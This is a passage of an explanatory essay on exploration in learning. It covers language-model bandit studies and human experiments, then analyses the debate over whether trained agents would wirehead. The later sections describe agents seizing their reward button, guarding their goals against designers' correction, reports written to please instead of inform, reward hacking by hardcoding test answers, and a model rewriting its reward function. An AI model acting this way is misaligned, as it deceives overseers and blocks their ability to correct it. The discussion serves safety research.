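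Experiments nevertheless suggest that negative reward can preserve the range of problems a model can solve. Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a method that gives penalties more weight than rewards. In Chen and colleagues' tests on OlympiadBench, the starting model solved 78.5% of problems within 256 attempts. It solved 68.7% after standard training, which weights rewards and penalties equally, and 74.6% after training with Zhu and colleagues' method. This fits the example of the two correct methods, in which rewarding the more common method makes the model less likely to use the other.

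Chen and colleagues went further by training with penalties alone on problems where the model had no successes. They gave each failed answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, which would have cancelled out the penalties. Pass@256 rose, which is surprising if each answer has its own separate score, because penalizing wrong answers then barely raises the probability of a rare correct one. A neural network shares its weights between answers, so making one faulty derivation less likely may also make similar ones less likely and leave more probability for different approaches. If so, a model can become more likely to give an answer it has never sampled, which a bandit with separate scores can barely do.

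### Choosing repeatedly within one prompt

A language model can also act as a bandit learner without any change to its weights. The prompt lists the options, the model's earlier choices and the rewards they brought. The model then picks again. Because the model sees the rewards, researchers can check whether it avoids options that brought poor ones.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), found that models did not explore robustly. Schmied and colleagues then looked for the reasons, mainly using Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In a typical task, the model is in a room with buttons of different colours and presses one at each of 50 steps.

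With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. UCB would have tried all ten in the first ten steps, and even random pressing would have covered nearly all of them within 50 steps. After about ten steps, the models hardly tried any new buttons and kept pressing the best one found so far. When Schmied and colleagues did not let the models reason in writing before choosing, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. If the best button is equally likely to be any of the ten, the larger models never press it in about 35% of runs.

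The smallest model also tended to copy. When Schmied and colleagues gave it histories that repeated one button up to 100 times, it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if that button gave low rewards. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Copying of this kind can make a model repeat low-reward actions, but the model learns nothing from repeating them, and the repetition does not come from random noise.

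In a further test, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the index of every button and then act on the result. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. But in 58% of all decisions, it calculated correctly and then made the greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. It followed its own calculation in only 22%. They call this the knowing-doing gap. What a model writes about an action's value may therefore differ from the value that guides its choice.

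Reinforcement learning made the models explore more and copy less, but did not remove either problem. After 30,000 updates on bandit tasks, the share of buttons tried by the smallest model had risen by 12 percentage points, after an initial fall. In histories with few repetitions, the share of copied choices dropped from 70% to 35%. Adding a reward of 1 for each button not yet tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The models also did much better when they had to try every button once at the start, which suggests that they can use information about the options but do not gather it themselves.

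The models had never pressed most of the neglected buttons, so those buttons had never given them a bad reward. The coverage figures therefore show premature commitment, but they do not measure how often a model returns to a button that once gave a reward of −10. Schmied and colleagues also call for research on larger, more capable models, which may explore differently.

The names of the options can influence a model's choices before it has seen any results. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that prior associations with words bias how language models explore in such tasks. It measures how many options a model tries, how often it switches and how much reward it loses, but these measures do not distinguish deliberate exploration from random choice or from the influence of an option's name. If a button were labelled "hot stove", a model might avoid it because of what it had learned about stoves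 from text, without ever having been penalized for pressing it.

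## Experiments with people

People already know that touching a hot stove hurts, so psychologists test exploration with made-up trees, beans and blocks. Some experiments measure how often people choose an option that looks poor, and others measure whether people keep avoiding an option that is actually good.

### Choosing an option that looks poor

Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, designed a game that separates value-blind exploration from the value-guided kind. In each round, the participant sees three trees and picks an apple from one of them. Bigger apples earn more. Apples from earlier picks are on display, so the participant can judge the trees before choosing. The three trees come from four types:

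- a familiar tree, with three apples on display
- a less familiar tree of similar quality, with one apple
- a new tree, with none
- a poor tree, with one apple that is smaller than the others

A participant who wants information has good reason to try the new tree. The poor tree looks worse than the other tree with one apple and is no more informative. But a participant who ignores values and chooses at random will pick the poor tree as often as any other. In half of the rounds participants pick one apple, and in the other half they pick six, so what they learn from the first pick can help with the next five. The researchers compare only first picks.

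Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, ran the game online with 580 people, who each played 400 rounds. Participants chose the poor tree in 3.9% of one-pick rounds and as their first pick in 5.0% of six-pick rounds. The 2021 study's percentages were out of all rounds, including the quarter in which the poor tree did not appear. If the 2022 percentages are too, participants chose the poor tree in 5.2% and 6.7% of the rounds in which it appeared.

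The formula that best fitted these choices combined Thompson sampling, a bonus for new trees and an epsilon-greedy component. Epsilon, the probability of choosing at random regardless of value, averaged 9.9% in one-pick rounds and 13.4% in six-pick rounds. When the poor tree is present, a third of random choices fall on it, so random choice would account for about 3.3% and 4.5% of choices in those rounds. That is roughly two-thirds of the times participants took the poor tree. Thompson sampling could account for some of the rest, because participants who have seen one small apple from a tree can't be sure the tree is poor.

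Participants chose the poor tree more often when information was useful, a difference that a fixed exploration rate (epsilon) would not produce. They earned less on the first pick of a six-pick round than on the single pick of a one-pick round, but their average across all six picks was higher.

Some of these choices could be mistakes. Dubois and colleagues argue against this because mistakes should be equally common in both kinds of round and have unusual response times, and they found neither pattern. But their argument applies only to the increase over one-pick rounds. The poor tree still got 3.9% of choices in one-pick rounds, where exploring has no benefit, and inattention could explain much of that.

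### Drugs and impulsivity

The 2021 study also tested whether drugs change this behaviour. Sixty volunteers took propranolol, which blocks some of the brain's noradrenaline receptors, or amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors, or a placebo. Dubois and colleagues excluded one volunteer for not engaging with the task. The propranolol group took the poor tree less often than the other two groups, by about 0.65 standard deviations compared with placebo. They were also more likely to repeat their choice when the same set of trees came up again. Amisulpride had no clear effect on either measure.

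However, *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (2022) tested the same two drugs and found that propranolol made choices noisier, if anything. The 2021 study had only about 20 people per group, so it is still unclear whether the drug makes choices more or less noisy.

Impulsive people chose the poor tree somewhat more often. Among the 580 online participants, scores on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire correlated with epsilon at 0.17, so they accounted for about 3% of the differences in epsilon between people. The link was strongest for questions about acting without thinking. A combined measure from several questionnaires correlated with epsilon at 0.26. Dubois and Hauser found no link between impulsiveness and the fitted measures of novelty-seeking or uncertainty. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* (2022) also reports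 a correlation of 0.26, between epsilon and symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in young people.

### Good options that people avoid

The hot stove effect predicts that people will correct a false belief that something is good but not a false belief that it is bad. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this with a computer game called BeanFest. According to Fazio's description in *BeanFest*, the beans range in shape from circular to oblong and have one to ten speckles, and each type has either a good or a bad outcome. Participants decide whether to "eat" each bean and find out its outcome only if they do.

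Participants learned the bad beans better than the good ones, consistent with the effect. They also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad. Fazio and colleagues tried several ways of making people more willing to eat beans, but the difference in learning disappeared only when participants also saw the outcomes of beans they had refused.

*Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003) found the same asymmetry in a small neural network that learned to tell good inputs from bad ones. When the network's judgments determined which inputs it approached, mistaken judgments that an input was bad lasted longer than mistaken judgments that one was good. The asymmetry therefore does not depend on a human dislike of losses.

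In the kitchen example, the robot's mistake comes from one unlucky morning. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, showed that people can make a similar mistake even when outcomes involve no luck. They call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a "learning trap". Suppose objects are either striped or spotted and either black or white, and only the white striped ones cause a loss. Someone who encounters one of these may conclude that all striped objects are bad. They then avoid the black striped ones too and never learn that those are good.

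Many participants fell into this trap, and it persisted despite several interventions that Rich and Gureckis expected to help. As with the beans, most people learned the correct rule if they saw the outcome of every object, including those they avoided. *The role of attentional processes* reports two further experiments with 324 participants. In the first, many again relied on a single feature and missed rewards. Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the trap persists even when people have many chances to discover their mistake, and that it substantially reduces their earnings.

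In later experiments, people fell into the trap less often when losses were common. Many trapped people switched to the correct rule after watching another learner use a different one, even when that rule was also wrong. In two experiments with 316 participants, trapped learners rarely noticed when the rule changed, and encouraging them to expect a change did not help.

### Children try more and lose more

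In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) turned the striped and spotted objects into a game for young children. The player starts with four stars and sees 16 blocks one at a time, four of each of four kinds, and decides whether to put each on a machine. A good block earns the player one star and a bad one loses the player two. Setting a block aside doesn't change the number of stars or reveal whether the block is good.

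A player who knew the rule from the start would finish with 16 stars, one who used only colour or only pattern with 12, and one who tried every block with 8. In a first study with 42 adults, 10% learned the correct rule and 69% learned a rule based on a single feature.

Liquin and Gopnik then compared 45 adults with 64 children aged four to seven, who played for stickers instead of stars. Participants decided whether to try each of the first four blocks, then guessed whether it was good before seeing any result. The first two rows of the table are estimates from a statistical model of those four decisions.

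| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying a block they expected to be good | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | 75.7% | 28.5% | 6.3% |
| Share of good blocks tried in the whole game | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Average stars or stickers at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

Children and adults made similar guesses about which blocks were bad, but the children were much more willing to try them. Nearly all the children (95%) correctly said that a bad block would lose them two stickers. Their exploration still depended partly on expected value, since even the youngest children were less likely to try a block if they expected it to be bad.

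Trying a block that is probably bad can be a sensible choice. Suppose a player thinks a block has a probability q of being good, and this kind of block will appear four times. If the player tries it now and continues only if it turns out to be good, the expected gain is

4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

This is positive whenever q is above one-third, so a player who thinks the block is 60% likely to be bad should still try it. On the block's last appearance, q would have to exceed two-thirds. Participants guessed only "good" or "bad" and did not say how sure they were, so the results don't show whether the children weighed the value of information or cared less about losing stickers.

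The youngest children's odds of learning the correct rule instead of a single-feature rule were about ten times those of adults. They finished with 2.4 fewer stars than adults, partly because the game ended before they could benefit enough from what they had learned. A player earns three stars from every four blocks with the correct rule and two with a single-feature rule. At those rates, the youngest children would have made up the difference after about ten more blocks if they used the correct rule consistently. In another study, Liquin and Gopnik found that children used what they had learned to earn more, though less efficiently than adults. In a test of the rule on blocks of a new colour, the difference between children and adults was no longer statistically significant.

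The evidence participants gathered seems to explain the difference in learning. People of any age who tried more blocks were more likely to learn the rule, and age made no clear difference once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for the number of blocks tried. In the later study, children given the kind of evidence adults usually gather learned like adults, and adults given child-like evidence learned like children.

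*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) argues that a long, protected childhood gives humans time to explore broadly before they have to pursue practical goals. The evidence on whether younger children explore more broadly is mixed. According to *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025), some studies find that random exploration declines between the ages of four and nine, while others find that younger children repeat themselves more and older children explore more broadly. In the three experiments in *What's in the Box?* (2023), preschoolers' choices about what to explore depended on the possible outcomes and on whether the information would be useful later.

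### Fear as a separate memory

If an agent stores only a single average value for each action, later gains can cancel out an early injury, as they would for the kitchen robot if it found the stove cold often enough. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) notes that the brain also has a separate Pavlovian fear system, which learns to associate a cue with harm and triggers avoidance. The paper proposes that this separate memory makes exploration safer.

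In the paper's simulations, an agent learns from the results of its actions, but a fear signal also pushes it towards avoidance, with a strength that depends on how uncertain the agent is. This flexible version gave the best balance between safety and efficient learning. The intrinsic fear network of Lipton and colleagues also keeps danger separate from reward, but it multiplies its danger estimate by a fixed factor.

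The paper also includes a simple virtual-reality experiment in which people approached something or withdrew from it. The flexible model captured both their choices and reaction times. The experiment is only a basic test of the model. A separate fear memory could also prolong false avoidance.

### What a fitted formula can show

A formula can describe people's choices without being the procedure they use. In the 2021 apple study, the best model predicted 55% of the choices not used to fit it, compared with 33% for guessing. A model with UCB in place of Thompson sampling fitted the 2022 data almost as well, and Dubois and Hauser acknowledge that their task cannot properly separate the two. Their estimate of epsilon hardly depended on which rule they used, so the evidence for a value-blind component is stronger than the evidence for either rule. But epsilon may also reflect mistakes, guesses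 and other behaviour that the rest of the formula leaves out.

These experiments also provide little evidence about options with strongly negative values. In the apple game, every apple earned something, and the poor tree's average was typically only a few units below the best on a scale from 2 to 10. In the block game, a bad block cost an adult four cents.

Results from choices with small value gaps can be misleading about choices with large ones. Suppose a person takes the worse of two options 5% of the time when the gap is 2. Both epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of 10% and Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 0.68 would produce this result. If the gap grew to 20, epsilon-greedy would still take the worse option 5% of the time, but Boltzmann exploration would take it about 2 times in 10 trillion. Dubois and colleagues found that adding an epsilon improved the fit even of models with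 Boltzmann-style noise, but they tested only the gaps in their game.

People also bring knowledge to these tasks that a simple learning agent lacks. They read the instructions, form general rules from a few examples, and know how many turns remain. They can change their minds after watching someone else, and they can avoid things they have never tried, such as an addictive drug, because they foresee the consequences.

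## Whether an agent that foresees the consequences would explore them

A person who has never taken cocaine can predict that it would feel good and still refuse it because of the consequences. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, started a long debate over whether trained agents would also leave some rewarding experiences untried. The main example is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, for instance by pressing the button its trainer uses to give reward.

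Wireheading has a high action value, because an agent that controls its own reward button can expect a lot of reward from pressing it. An agent that refuses to press it must have learned to pursue something else, such as a clean kitchen, and must predict that pressing the button would interfere with that goal. In this debate, an action looks bad to the agent if it would interfere with the agent's current goals, even if it would bring a large reward.

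### Turner's argument from incomplete exploration

Turner asks whether training by reward produces what he calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Convergence theorems give one reason to expect this, since they guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy that earns the most reward.

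He illustrates such a guarantee with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to. If a drug on the other side of the world is extremely rewarding, its value spreads back through the states that lead to it until it reaches a person's current situation, and the person sets off to get it. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 per step for its work, or 10 per step once it reaches a reward button 30 steps away, and rewards are discounted by 1% per step. Working forever is worth 100, while going to the button is worth 740 even if the robot gets nothing on the way. A robot using value iteration therefore goes to the button.

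Turner then argues that real agents escape this:

1. The theorems apply only if the agent tries everything, as the convergence conditions for Q-learning require.
2. A real agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself.
3. Capable agents therefore won't explore that way, "because that would be stupid".
4. So nothing forces them to try wireheading, and the theorems do not show that they will end up pursuing reward.

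Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that are certain to learn supports the second step, at least for agents that act in the real world. In a simulation, an agent can die and restart many times, so the danger of trying everything does not rule out training it that way.

The fourth step shows only that wireheading is not guaranteed. Pressing a button is not lethal, so an agent could avoid every lethal action and still press it. Value iteration is also an awkward example because it works from a complete description of the environment, including the rewards, so an agent using it could find the drug by calculation, without any trials. The requirement to try everything applies to methods that learn from their own experience, such as Q-learning.

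Turner also expects agents to leave the button alone because of what reward does during training. Suppose a trainer presses the button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these were probably about trash. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already had them and they contributed to the action. A robot that later learns what the button does may therefore have no motive to press it. If it is intelligent, it can also predict that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing and to stop putting trash away.

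This protects only an agent that can predict what pressing the button will do. Turner accepts that a robot that hits the button by accident early in training will become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effect, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

### Agents that protect their goals

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, developed the argument about foresight in the discussion of Turner's essay. If reward almost always comes with a completed task in an agent's early experience, the agent might come to pursue task completion, reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to say which. If it mostly pursues task completion, and is by then smart, self-aware and in control of its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations in which one comes without the other, because entering them would change its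 goals and it would stop pursuing the task. Byrnes compares this with his own avoidance of highly addictive drugs.

In another example from the debate, an agent has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent chooses its own actions and predicts that the blueberry would change what it pursues, it can stay out of the maze. The training algorithm then never processes the reward of 100, because it learns only from what the agent experiences.

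The fact that people avoid drugs is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent would turn down reward to protect its other goals. One participant in the debate suggested that most people avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. Suppose a drug gives 20 units of pleasure today and takes away 1 unit on each of the next hundred days. Someone who wants only pleasure should refuse it, and so should someone who wants to protect other goals. The two motives conflict only if the experience would bring more reward overall, as in Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that simulates a lifetime of wonderful experiences. Many people say they would refuse to enter the machine, but a commenter with a background in neuroscience argued that even this refusal could come from a crude estimate of future reward that gives very heavy weight to the thought of abandoning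 one's family.

Foresight does not always prevent harmful choices, either. Another commenter pointed to obesity, since many people keep eating sugary and fatty food although they know it harms their health.

An agent that protects its goals might still take control of the button. Quintin Pope remarks in Turner's essay that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. It would then hold the button without pressing it for reward.

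Byrnes would be glad if agents could permanently avoid wireheading, but he did not present his argument as reassuring, because the same ability would let an agent make its goals permanent before its designers had finished correcting them.

### A learned habit of trying new things

One commenter doubted that training would produce such caution. In a complicated environment, an agent that tries new things in case they are good will often get more reward than one that doesn't, so training should strengthen this habit. The commenter expected it to push agents towards subtly manipulating the people who reward them.

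Turner replied that the habit might start out general but would later exclude experiences that would obviously change the agent's values for the worse. People probably find it unpleasant to notice that their values have changed for the worse, and the unpleasantness would act as a penalty. For example, he said he is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. He was not very confident that the same would happen in AI systems.

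The reply leaves a gap in the most important case, when the robot presses its own reward button. If the robot tries something that makes it neglect the kitchen, its trainer gives it less reward, and it can learn to be careful with similar experiences. If it presses the button, it gets more reward and no penalty from the trainer. For the habit of caution to cover this case, the robot would have to generalize from milder ones, or its older goals would have to remain strong enough to make it treat the change as a loss. Another participant raised the second possibility about people, asking whether old motives that have weakened might become active again and produce the regret.

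Training might also strengthen the opposite habit of sticking to what has worked. A commenter who raised this was unsure which habit would prevail. That would depend partly on how often trying new things turned out well during training.

### Small differences that need no exploration

Another objection applies whether or not the agent would try dramatic experiments. Byrnes's argument fits an environment in which reward and task completion differ only in a few extreme situations, such as when the agent seizes the reward button. But reward may differ slightly from the agent's goal almost everywhere. If people rate an agent's answers, for example, it can nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer they will rate highest.

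Suppose the kitchen robot describes its work honestly in 90% of its reports and says whatever will please its owner in the other 10%. Pleasing reports earn 0.01 more reward on average. If the robot learns as a gradient bandit with a learning rate of 0.1, the share of pleasing reports reaches 50% after about 6,600 reports, ignoring random fluctuations. The robot never has to try anything rare, because it already writes a pleasing report one time in ten. Foresight also helps it less, since there is no single experience it could avoid.

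Byrnes replied that a behaviour with slightly higher reward wins only if other things are equal. Regularization, which keeps a learned policy simple or close to its starting point, can favour another behaviour. A common version subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy that best balances reward and penalty makes 10.9% of the robot's reports pleasing, hardly more than at the start. With a weight of 0.001, the share is over 99.9%. Whether small differences in reward change the agent therefore depends on their size relative to the penalty.

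### Trying something once and then refusing it

Peli Grietzer suggested that an agent might not need to foresee the effect of an experience before trying it. In his example, a man who cares about mathematics and studies it every evening takes ketamine before studying. He has a good time, but the work goes terribly. The pleasure makes him somewhat more inclined to do it again, but he has also learned that ketamine ruins his work. Because he already cares strongly about mathematics, he ends up less likely to take ketamine again, despite the reward.

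This works only if a single reward changes the agent less than its new knowledge does. For example, a gradient bandit with two actions and a learning rate of 0.1 might choose the risky action with a probability of 1%. If trying that action once brings 2 units more reward than usual, the probability rises to about 1.5%, a change that the agent's existing goals might easily outweigh. If it brings 100 units more, the probability rises to almost 100%. Some training methods limit such jumps, such as GRPO, in which a single success in a group of failures has the same effect whether its reward was 1 or 100.

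The agent also needs some way to store and use what it learned about the consequences. A gradient bandit has no way to do this, so after taking ketamine it retains only a higher probability of taking it again.

Grietzer proposed an experiment to test the idea. Researchers would first train an agent in a game that rewards high jumps, then add green potions that lower its jumps but multiply its reward enough to leave it better off. For example, if a normal jump of height 10 earns 10 units, the potion might reduce the height to 6 and double the reward per unit of height, for a total of 12. A tabular Q-learning agent would come to prefer the potion after enough trials. Grietzer tentatively predicted that an agent with a strong learned tendency to avoid anything that lowers its jumps would refuse the potion after trying it. Grietzer had not yet run the experiment when a reader later asked about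 the result.

### Which learning algorithms the argument covers

*Reward is not the optimization target* originally suggested that its main lessons apply to reinforcement learning in general. In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO. Model-free methods adjust behaviour directly from rewards, while model-based methods learn to predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan.

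This restriction excludes some clear counterexamples, such as AIXI, the idealized Bayesian agent, which Turner agrees would seize its reward signal. Critics objected that it also excludes the cases that matter, including people, who plan at least their important decisions. The restriction also fits poorly with the argument from foresight, because an agent must be able to predict what pressing the button would do in order to refuse it for the sake of its goals.

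A network might learn to make such predictions even if it is trained with a model-free method. One critic illustrated this with a slot machine that has two arms, only one of which pays well. A simple network that doesn't see past rewards learns to choose the left arm. If the arms are then swapped, it keeps choosing left, and further training changes this only slowly. A second network, trained by the same method through many swaps, has a memory and sees its past rewards. After a swap, it might choose the wrong arm about five times and then abruptly switch, even though its weights stay fixed.

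The second network behaves as if it were using Bayes' rule. Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that a swap has just happened start at 1 to 1,000. Each failure to pay multiplies these odds by 4, so after five failures a swap is more likely than not. The critic concluded that a method with no explicit plan for getting reward can produce an agent that has one. But the example does not show that this agent would tamper with the machine, because the agent is following reward inside a game it has played many times.

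Turner returned to the subject in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), after language models had become known for exploiting flaws in their tests, for example by writing the expected answers directly into a program. He argued that such a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, which differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He also cited an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

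That rate is low enough to suggest that the model was not trying to maximize its reward signal whenever it could. But at that rate, over a long training run of 8,192,000 rollouts with the same opportunity, a model would rewrite its reward about 2,000 times, and training would reinforce the attempts that raised its reward.

Turner also withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would not learn what reward is until late in training, after it had formed other goals. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about it may be present from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He acknowledges that researchers cannot yet reliably test why a model took an action, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour.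 A commenter on the follow-up argued that some recent models try to solve the task as the tests define it, which is closer to pursuing reward than to doing what people intended, but that they probably would not take control of the reward mechanism.

### What the argument requires

Byrnes's agent controls its situation, but many agents in training do not. Under epsilon-greedy, the training code will sometimes make the kitchen robot press a reward button within its reach, regardless of what the robot predicts. A designer can also start an episode right next to the button or train the agent on another agent's recorded experience. When a language model samples from its own policy, its predictions can influence what it tries, but the designer still sets the prompts and the temperature. Researchers reported in 2026 that current language models, given enough information about their training, can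 reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration.

Random single movements are unlikely to take an agent all the way to a distant outcome it would avoid. If the button is twenty steps away, a robot that assigns a negative value to reaching it can turn back after each random step, and long random sequences are extremely rare. But an agent that draws random action values and follows them for a whole episode, as in Osband and colleagues' method, may take all twenty steps deliberately. Language models fall in between. The sampling software randomizes one token at a time, but a single unlikely word can commit the model to a plan, because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

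The prediction also depends on when the agent learns. Byrnes had in mind an agent that learns online, during the experience itself, so each blueberry it eats immediately makes it want blueberries more. If it cares about raspberries, it should avoid blueberries. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier work on agents that develop goals of their own, seems to predict that the same agent would eat them. Byrnes explained that the earlier work is mostly about training that updates the agent after the episode and, like evolution, favours whole policies that earned more reward. Such training favours agents that eat the blueberry over agents that pass it up, so an agent that loves raspberries should eat the blueberry to preserve that love and get raspberries later.

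Refusal is easily trained away when training compares several attempts at a task. If a model refuses a rewarding behaviour in 99.9% of its rollouts, a training step with 8,192 rollouts will still include about eight that contain the behaviour, and GRPO will reinforce those over the refusals. To keep the chance of any lapse below 10% over 1,000 such steps, or 8,192,000 rollouts, the model would have to lapse less than once in 78 million rollouts.

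The table shows how these conditions combine when the experience in question is wireheading.

| Agent and training | Likely result | Does the agent avoid wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code adds random actions, and the button is one action away | The agent presses it by accident | No |
| Training code adds random single actions, the button is many steps away, and the agent predicts that pressing would harm its goals | It turns back after each random step | Almost always |
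| The agent follows one randomly drawn set of action values for a whole episode | It goes to the button whenever the drawn values favour it | Not while it is uncertain |
| The agent samples its own behaviour but cannot predict the effect | It may stumble on the button, and training then reinforces this | Only if the behaviour is rare enough |
| The agent controls its experience, learns online, pursues a goal other than reward and predicts the effect | It stays away from the start | Yes |
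| The agent has the same goal and foresight, but training favours whole policies by total reward after each episode | It may collect the reward to protect its goal | Not reliably |
| The agent plans for the highest predicted reward | It goes to the button on purpose | No |

Foresight appears in rows with opposite results because an agent's actions depend on what it pursues as well as what it predicts. A robot that pursues a clean kitchen and a robot that pursues reward can make the same correct prediction about the button, but only the robot that pursues reward will press it.

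A language model's early knowledge of reward therefore affects Turner's argument in two ways. The model may be able to predict the effect of wireheading before first trying it, whereas a child in a crib cannot predict the effect of cocaine. But training can also reinforce thoughts about reward from the beginning, and a model that comes to pursue reward has a reason to seek out wireheading, which Byrnes's agent would avoid.

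An agent can also be wrong about how an experience would change it. If the kitchen robot falsely predicts that learning to use the stove would make it neglect its other work, it will stay at the cupboard. As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the false belief will last because the agent never takes the action that would disprove it.
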